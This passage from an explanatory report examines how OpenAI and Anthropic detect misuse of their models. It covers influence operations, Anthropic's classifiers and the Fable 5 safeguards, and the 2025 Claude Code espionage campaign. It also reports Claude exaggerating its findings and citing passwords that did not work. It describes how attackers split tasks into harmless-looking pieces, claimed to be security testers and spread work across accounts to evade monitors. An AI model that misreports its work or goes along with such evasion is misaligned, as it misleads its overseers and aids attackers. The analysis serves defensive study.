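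### OpenAI's reports from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published case reports regularly since then. For an article on an early batch, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Dark Reading asked the company what exactly it does to disrupt such actors and had no reply by publication. Later reports give far more detail about the operations, but not much more about how OpenAI found them.

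OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers an apparent Chinese surveillance project and a campaign that produced anti-American articles in Spanish. The June 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten cases, including fake job applicants, malware and a returning influence operation. By the October 2025 edition, which has the same title as June's, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024.

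That is about two a month, compared with Facebook's three a month between 2017 and 2020. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts only networks it both shut down and reported, so it may have shut down more, and because the cases range from a single account to a whole scam centre.

OpenAI's October report also includes a real example of a decomposition attack. The models refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many other requests from banned actors, such as translating a text or building a website, fell into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone".

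Scams best show how hard it is to judge intent from text alone. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. A pensioner checking a suspicious message and a scammer polishing the same message both submit scam text. If a classifier relied only on the text and caught both groups equally well, as few as one in four of its flags would be for scammers.

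### A police user and an odd hashtag

The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which links one ChatGPT account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister, but the model refused. The user's ideas included posting hostile comments from fake accounts and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents.

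At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report included five topics from the draft plan. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal had not protected Takaichi.

OpenAI does not disclose what first drew its attention to the account. The refused request is an obvious candidate, because a classifier could easily have flagged it. But it may have gone unnoticed until later, or investigators may already have been watching the account and let it run. The status reports were far more useful to investigators than the refused request, because the reports contained claims they could check.

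One report listed hashtags that the operation had launched, including a strange phrase that OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts using it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In November, a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel had posted the same video under both versions, which suggests that the operators had corrected their own Japanese. Unconnected people are unlikely to invent the same awkward phrase within two weeks of each other, so it was much stronger evidence of a link than a popular hashtag would have been.

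The user also described a website that exposed personal details of more than 20 dissidents, calling it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appeared in the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a large Chinese influence operation. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's attribution therefore rests partly on work that Meta had done two years earlier.

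Other matches were weaker. The user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. Anyone could have read that report, so the match doesn't show on its own that the user had inside knowledge.

The posts that investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. According to the user, the teams ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. OpenAI discovered the campaign because someone asked ChatGPT for help with office paperwork. It would have missed the campaign if it had searched only for propaganda written by ChatGPT.

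The user described 300 operators in one province and thousands of accounts, but OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot prove or disprove all of this. People who write status reports for their bosses also have a reason to make their work sound impressive. Even so, one update reported modest results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

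The Takaichi videos had single-digit views, but views are a poor measure of harm when the aim is to wear down one person. The user claimed that the teams had filed thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of a critic named Hui Bo. The account was restricted when OpenAI checked in November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

### Two clusters with China-based users

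Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that were arguing about American technology policy. OpenAI calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese, used VPNs to hide their location, and asked for comments and cartoons in the voices of ordinary Americans angry that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. OpenAI does not say what first led investigators to either group.

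Investigators found the generated text and images on X, where accounts that looked inauthentic had posted them alongside links to real news stories about electricity prices. The users had also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, which described how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform noticed them. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

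Many real Americans held the opinions in the comments, as with the Russian posts of 2016, so a classifier that judged only the comments would have had little evidence that they came from state-linked accounts.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a platform with comments. Others asked for assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents in the style of Chinese public security work. OpenAI took this as a sign that the accounts probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

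OpenAI then linked a separate set of X accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" on weaker evidence. These accounts had been claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says is false. None of those posts contained text from OpenAI's models, so it relied on the accounts' behaviour on X. Accounts from one set reposted material from the other, and accounts from both quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X later suspended them independently. Any one of these facts could be coincidence, but together they reasonably support OpenAI's description of the link as "likely".

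OpenAI was also investigating attacks on its own reputation and on the data centres its industry needs, so it has an interest in tying criticism of data centres to Beijing. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and outsiders can check the X posts, but only OpenAI can see the prompts.

OpenAI was candid about the limited impact of "Tech and Tariffs," rating it Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures from one to six how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading.

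### A tip from WhatsApp

The scam case of July 2026 began when WhatsApp sent OpenAI a lead. OpenAI went on to ban a network of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places the network "very likely" in Cambodia and probably in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. WhatsApp gets user reports that AI companies lack, because the people who receive the scam messages are its users.

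Once investigators had the accounts, they learned a lot about the network from the content. People in the network used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, invent investment experts and forge legal notices. They also used it to handle staff announcements, fines for employees, records of workers' debts and visa problems. Some wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that offered flights and meals, which may explain how OpenAI could name the city. OpenAI did not publish how it linked the accounts to one another.

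The scammers' own messages suggested that they had been in touch with hundreds of targets and that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses. Banks and police would be better able to do that, and OpenAI shared information with the authorities and other companies.

Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Some of the people typing scam messages may have been prisoners in the compound, but OpenAI could not tell which. Banning the accounts was still reasonable, but a ban is weak evidence that a user deserves punishment, and a classifier cannot tell from a fake investment pitch whether a prisoner wrote it.

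OpenAI had worked from a partner's tip before. In the case it named "No Bell", Meta's lead took investigators to one account, probably in Russia, that was writing articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. A photo of "Godsin" also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. These checks required someone to think of them but no special access.

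### How investigators join accounts and name an actor

Accounts are harder to link when an operation spans several countries, because they share neither a language nor a location. In OpenAI's "Trolling Stone" case, people in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere were defending an alleged Russian cult leader who was under arrest in Argentina. Their comments appeared on the same Facebook pages and articles. A Russian-speaking user also exposed an apparent link by asking ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be meant for a colleague in Pakistan.

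Investigators can use text matching to trace where an account's output went, but only if the company still has the text. In another Russian case, a user asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, under six different accounts. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57. OpenAI attributed the difference to the number of followers each account had, because the same prompt had produced all the tweets.

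Investigators need better evidence to name who is behind the accounts. In one hacking case in OpenAI's October 2025 report, Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. Their methods overlapped with those of groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described, and at least one person had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The email address is stronger evidence than the language, because over a billion people read Chinese and normally only one person or team controls an email address.

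In the other case, the users wrote Korean, worked on malware and kept hours that fitted East Asian time zones. A report by the security firm Trellix tied similar activity to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. This evidence fits North Korea, but the language and hours also fit users in South Korea, and OpenAI declined to attribute the activity itself. It still banned the accounts, which was sensible. Before banning users, a provider needs to know that they are building malware for criminal or hostile use, but not which government they work for.

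Sometimes even the purpose of the accounts is uncertain. In February 2026 OpenAI banned a small set of accounts used to draft emails to American officials and analysts on behalf of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and mostly worked mainland office hours. The emails offered well-paid but vaguely described consulting work, which resembles how intelligence services recruit. OpenAI admitted that some requests also looked like plausible job invitations, and it could not tell if anyone had sent the emails. A mistaken ban is easier to imagine here than in the other cases in OpenAI's report.

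### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI described eleven cases in its reports of February, June, July and August 2026, and said how the investigation began in three of them. Two began with tips from Meta and WhatsApp. The third began with AI-generated posts on social media, but OpenAI did not explain how it found them.

All eight of those investigations could have begun with a classifier flag, or none of them. OpenAI has a decent reason not to say, since an operator who learns what triggered a flag will avoid doing it again. The reports show what investigators can do once they have been pointed to an account, but they can't settle whether investigators or classifiers find sophisticated abuse first.

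The four reports also don't include the number of accounts that OpenAI banned by mistake and later restored. They cover cases that OpenAI was confident enough to publish, so errors would be rare in these cases even if they were common among its other bans.

The users who were caught were often careless. In one scam network, users who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The police user gave confidential reports to an American company even though, by the user's own account, the teams had Chinese models on their own machines. OpenAI's report is based on the habits of that one person. If the province really had 300 operators, nobody knows how many of the others wrote their reports on a local model and left no trace at OpenAI.

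Known actors are also easier to spot. Several of OpenAI's cases involve groups that came back after a ban, and others match groups that a security firm had already described. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection. This is a good reason to publish such reports, but each success mostly helps investigators find similar cases and does little to help them find new actors.

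One exception is the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that users in Russia were promoting and that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) calls it previously unreported, as far as the company knows. Investigators followed the social media posts to the institute's website, sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. An article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Outsiders could also check the institute's claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers the institute listed said it had falsely claimed a connection to them.

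OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two cases from October 2026, a Russian front organisation in Latin America and a group of invented journalists run from Iran. The seven Iranian personas placed nearly 100 articles over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. It is unclear how much of that time the operation's members spent on ChatGPT.

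The Russian operation had more effect. Some of its false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, and OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its members used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior.

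OpenAI could estimate how much it misses, without revealing its methods, by counting how many of its partners' leads it was already investigating. If partners sent 20 good leads in a year and OpenAI already had open investigations into five, that would suggest it catches about a quarter of operations. The estimate would be rough because the leads aren't a fair sample of all operations. Meta and WhatsApp notice the ones that are busy on their own platforms, and quieter ones are probably harder for everyone to find. A rough figure would still be better than nothing, but the four reports don't include one.

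Ten of the eleven cases also involve only ChatGPT accounts. The exception is a romance scam in Indonesia, whose operators used one API account to run a flirtatious chatbot and had asked ChatGPT for help connecting it. People tell a chatbot what they are doing, who their boss is and what went wrong yesterday. Software that calls an API usually sends only the task, so an investigator reading its logs may find thousands of requests with no explanation of their purpose.

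## Anthropic's classifiers and the launch of Claude Fable 5: the cost of false positives

An API request often comes with no explanation of its purpose, so the provider has to decide from the text alone whether the model should answer. Anthropic automates much of that decision with "constitutional classifiers". These classifiers became far more noticeable in June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5 and deliberately set them to block many harmless requests.

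### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic uses these rules to generate synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trains a smaller model on them to serve as the filter.

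Anthropic therefore doesn't need a large collection of real requests from people planning chemical attacks, which would be hard to find. It can also change a rule, generate new examples and train the filter again. But the filter's accuracy depends on how well the artificial examples cover real requests. If they include no questions from nurses about overdoses, the filter may mistake a nurse's question for an attempt to poison someone.

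The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers, from early 2025, had one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

### The January 2026 design

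Each of the old filters read only one side of the exchange, which let attackers get the model to disguise a harmful answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together and keeps checking while the model writes. It was harder to defeat but cost 50% more to run.

The team brought the cost down by putting a probe in front. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

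p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the extra work is tiny. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the extra work at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

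A single odd token can make the score spike, and one flag is enough to stop an answer. During training, the team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to passages where the probe was most confident of harm. This weighting heavily penalised confident false alarms, but not low scores on the innocent opening of an answer that later turned harmful.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads both sides of the conversation. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and roughly one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a refusal.

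| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The figure includes correct refusals, but harmful queries are so rare that nearly all the refusals must be false positives.

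Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old filters refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new design cut refusals by about a third from that level. The rest of the drop probably came from other changes, such as where the team set the threshold. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

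The team also reported an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one serious breach, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight.

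That is a good result, but a rate based on one breach is uncertain. A second breach would have given the final design a worse rate than both intermediate ones. The hours add up to about ten months of full-time work for one person, and a state could put in far more. The attackers' skills also matter. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most expert red-teamers lack the biological knowledge to judge how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have little experience of attacking models.

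False positives also cluster around sensitive subjects, which the average refusal rate does not show. In the team's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of partners who defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When one of these classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This fallback does much less damage to a wrongly flagged user than a ban would.

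Without the classifiers, anyone could have used Fable 5 for the kind of hacking that had led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos models. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also set a wider "safety margin" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026) than at any earlier launch. Within this margin, the classifiers block requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless.

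Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous), and a request for a working break-in tool scores 90. If the classifier blocks everything above 80, an attacker can get through by rewording the request until it scores 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block the reworded request, but it would also block every honest request that scores between 40 and 80, and there are probably far more of those than reworded attacks.

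The margin is hardest to set in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
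| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, reading security logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

A penetration tester with a signed contract is doing legitimate work, so blocking her is a false positive in the ordinary sense. Under Anthropic's rules, however, the classifier is supposed to block her, so she would still be blocked even if the company eliminated every mistake in the bottom row of the table.

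Prohibited and benign requests can also be hard to tell apart. A request to debug malware, which is prohibited, may include the same malicious file as a request to reverse engineer it, which is benign.

### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% from January, which was a share of queries, not sessions. If each session had 50 queries and flags were spread randomly across queries, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of queries. The January system also covered only weapons-related content, while Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry.

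Flags aren't spread randomly across users. If 4% of users worked in security or biology and hit a fallback in every session, and nobody else ever did, the average share of sessions with a fallback would still be about 4%. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with a model that worked smoothly for most people but was close to useless for a few professions.

Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

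Independent tests give some idea of the effect on scientific work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%. When the testers counted refusals as wrong, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI. The lower score overstates the loss for anyone with fallback switched on, because Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the refused questions.

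In September Anthropic released updated versions of both models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again differ only in their safeguards and allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos scored 60.9% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 55.8%, even with Opus models taking over the blocked tasks. The safeguards therefore kept Fable from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

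### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page technical report, that one safeguard would make the model give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Although the rate was tiny, the policy drew fierce criticism. Goldman quotes open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described it as "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Former Anthropic employee Behnam Neyshabur worried about the effect on researchers building AI to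 study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. According to the company, users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

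This argument has some merit, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But under the hidden policy, a researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it, so the company would have lost the complaints that help it find errors. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

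### The stricter classifier of July

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

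Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an improved classifier. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic reported that the bypass had given nobody a dangerous new ability, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocking the technique therefore did little to hinder attackers, but it may have helped end the export controls, since Anthropic developed the classifier while working closely with the government.

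Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, objected. "Routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense," she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that attackers could turn to foreign models or models with downloadable weights, while most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. She compared this to the 1990s, when American export controls on strong encryption led browsers to ship with weak encryption that criminals could break. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and run up computing costs.

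Her argument is convincing for ordinary bugs. If Opus 4.8 can find them too, a fallback slows defenders without hindering attackers who use another model. Her argument is weaker for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The block deprives defenders of a real ability, but it also keeps that ability from attackers until a rival releases an equally good model. The main uncertainty is how long that will take, which will probably differ from one model to the next.

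### Narrowing the filters

Biology had the broadest filter at launch. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough for a model that could do parts of a scientist's job. Fable 5 therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in more detail which harmless uses were exempt, produced new training data and retrained the filter. If the mix of requests stayed about the same, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

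The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians, who ask about symptoms, lab results and treatment. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, although its classifiers did not stop every biology case in 2026. The announcement has no figure for how much more misuse the narrower filter lets through, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate filtering and how much from accepting more risk.

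The cybersecurity filter changed in September. With Fable 5.1, users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but the two measures are different. Part of the drop came from a new rule that let people use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The new rule helps defenders, but, as with Meta's drop in enforcement mistakes, the drop in interventions doesn't show that the system became more accurate.

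*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The size of these cuts suggests that the launch settings were much broader than they needed to be in the long run, though it doesn't show that Anthropic could have had the narrower filters ready in June.

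### Who pays, and the case for launching anyway

A fallback can be awkward for a developer in ways a percentage doesn't show. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a page the user didn't write can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation at that point, it may cause another fallback.

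Direct API customers get automatic fallback only if they set it up. Without it, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for the success code could continue without a proper answer.

Some users also pay for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic charges for a biology request that the classifier blocks before any output, but not for a cybersecurity request blocked at the same point. It charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it includes biology because the false-positive rate there is among the lowest. A biologist with a legitimate question can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

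Anthropic's main defence is that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. For most people this is a good argument, because they got a better model sooner and their requests rarely triggered a fallback. Even a biologist whose requests were blocked was no worse off than if the launch had been delayed, since Opus 4.8 had been the best generally available Claude model until then.

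The argument is less convincing for defenders, who care about their position relative to attackers. The July classifier is also harder to justify this way, because it reduced ordinary coding performance on a model that people had already used. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait. Goldman notes that just over a week before the launch, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

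Anthropic might have done better to have access for professionals ready on the first day. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had no timeline for its formal Mythos 5 access programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). It had promised some researchers biology access within weeks, but did not announce the first participants until September.

### From the request to the person

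If a penetration tester and a criminal hacker send the same words, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. In trusted access programmes, the provider therefore verifies who a user is and what work they do, then loosens the safeguards for that user.

This can work because the base rates differ. Suppose one in 50 unknown accounts that ask for exploit code belongs to an attacker, but only one in 5,000 vetted accounts does (both figures are invented). Blocking the request would stop 49 honest users for each attacker in the first group and 4,999 in the second. The provider can reasonably block the first group and answer the second, even though their requests are identical.

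In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from its weapons classifiers, on a small scale. In April 2026 it opened a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals who used its Opus models. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon.

Mythos was harder to get. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to an early version, which Anthropic had by then given to more than 200 companies and governments. In October Anthropic brought its Mythos models into the verification programme and divided the programme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

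| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default user limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

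Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams need stronger evidence, such as a recognised accreditation, proof of their past work or staff with security certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier.

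Opening a tier to individuals partly answers Moussouris's complaint that most defenders would never qualify. It won't help people who can't or won't provide ID, and a small testing firm must be at least a year old unless it has other credentials. Approved users may still have some requests blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Vetting also gives attackers a new target, because an account with looser safeguards is worth more to them than an ordinary one. This is presumably why Anthropic makes members replace API keys at least every seven days and will soon stop accepting long-lived keys. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data for a time to check for misuse.

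For biology, Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members get a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, and the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic had expanded this program too by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Under its own version, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations. Since the end of April 2026, it has limited a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides for itself who counts as a defender. An approved firm can offer its clients faster and deeper work than one still waiting for a decision, so these reviews affect competition between security companies as well as safety.

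Vetting is much harder when a customer resells access to the model, because vetting the reseller does not vet its customers. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm's staff can get approval to use Claude on behalf of clients, as long as the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. But a start-up whose own customers prompt the model can't yet get approval.

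## The Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025: an attack split into harmless-looking tasks

In September 2025, a group of hackers used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool with which the model writes and runs code by itself. The hackers told Claude that they worked in security. Anthropic did not open its verification programme for security professionals until April 2026, so at the time anyone could simply make that claim.

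Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a group it labelled GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

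### Small jobs and a cover story

The operators built a framework, a program that ran between them and Claude. When an operator entered a target, the framework gave separate copies of Claude small technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network, testing a password or sorting the contents of a database. The framework kept track of the whole attack, so each copy could do its job without any information about what the job was for. The operators' other tools were mostly ordinary open-source testing software.

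The operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. This made even the more suspicious tasks look reasonable, because real testers try passwords and look for ways into a client's network.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, told a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025 that the group spread the work across many accounts and hid where its traffic came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026). A monitor that read everything one account had done would have seen only part of the campaign.

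Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from scanning to breaking in and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the next step. Graham compared the output to that of a ten-person team under one human manager.

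The operators had good reason to check. Claude often exaggerated what it had found, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

### What raised the alarm

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Graham testified that the company runs several automated detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for patterns found in known malware. One of these systems immediately prompted a human investigation, but he did not say which. Anthropic's report adds only that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection.

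Both descriptions could be right if the system responded to the content of requests, but a request that triggered it took a long time to arrive. Suppose each request had an independent one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of triggering a detector. Ten requests would almost certainly all get through. Over 3,000 requests, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 95%.

Once investigators were looking, they had signals in both the content of the requests and the behaviour of the accounts, but nearly all of these signals also had an innocent explanation.

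| What Anthropic could see | Kind of signal | Possible innocent explanation |
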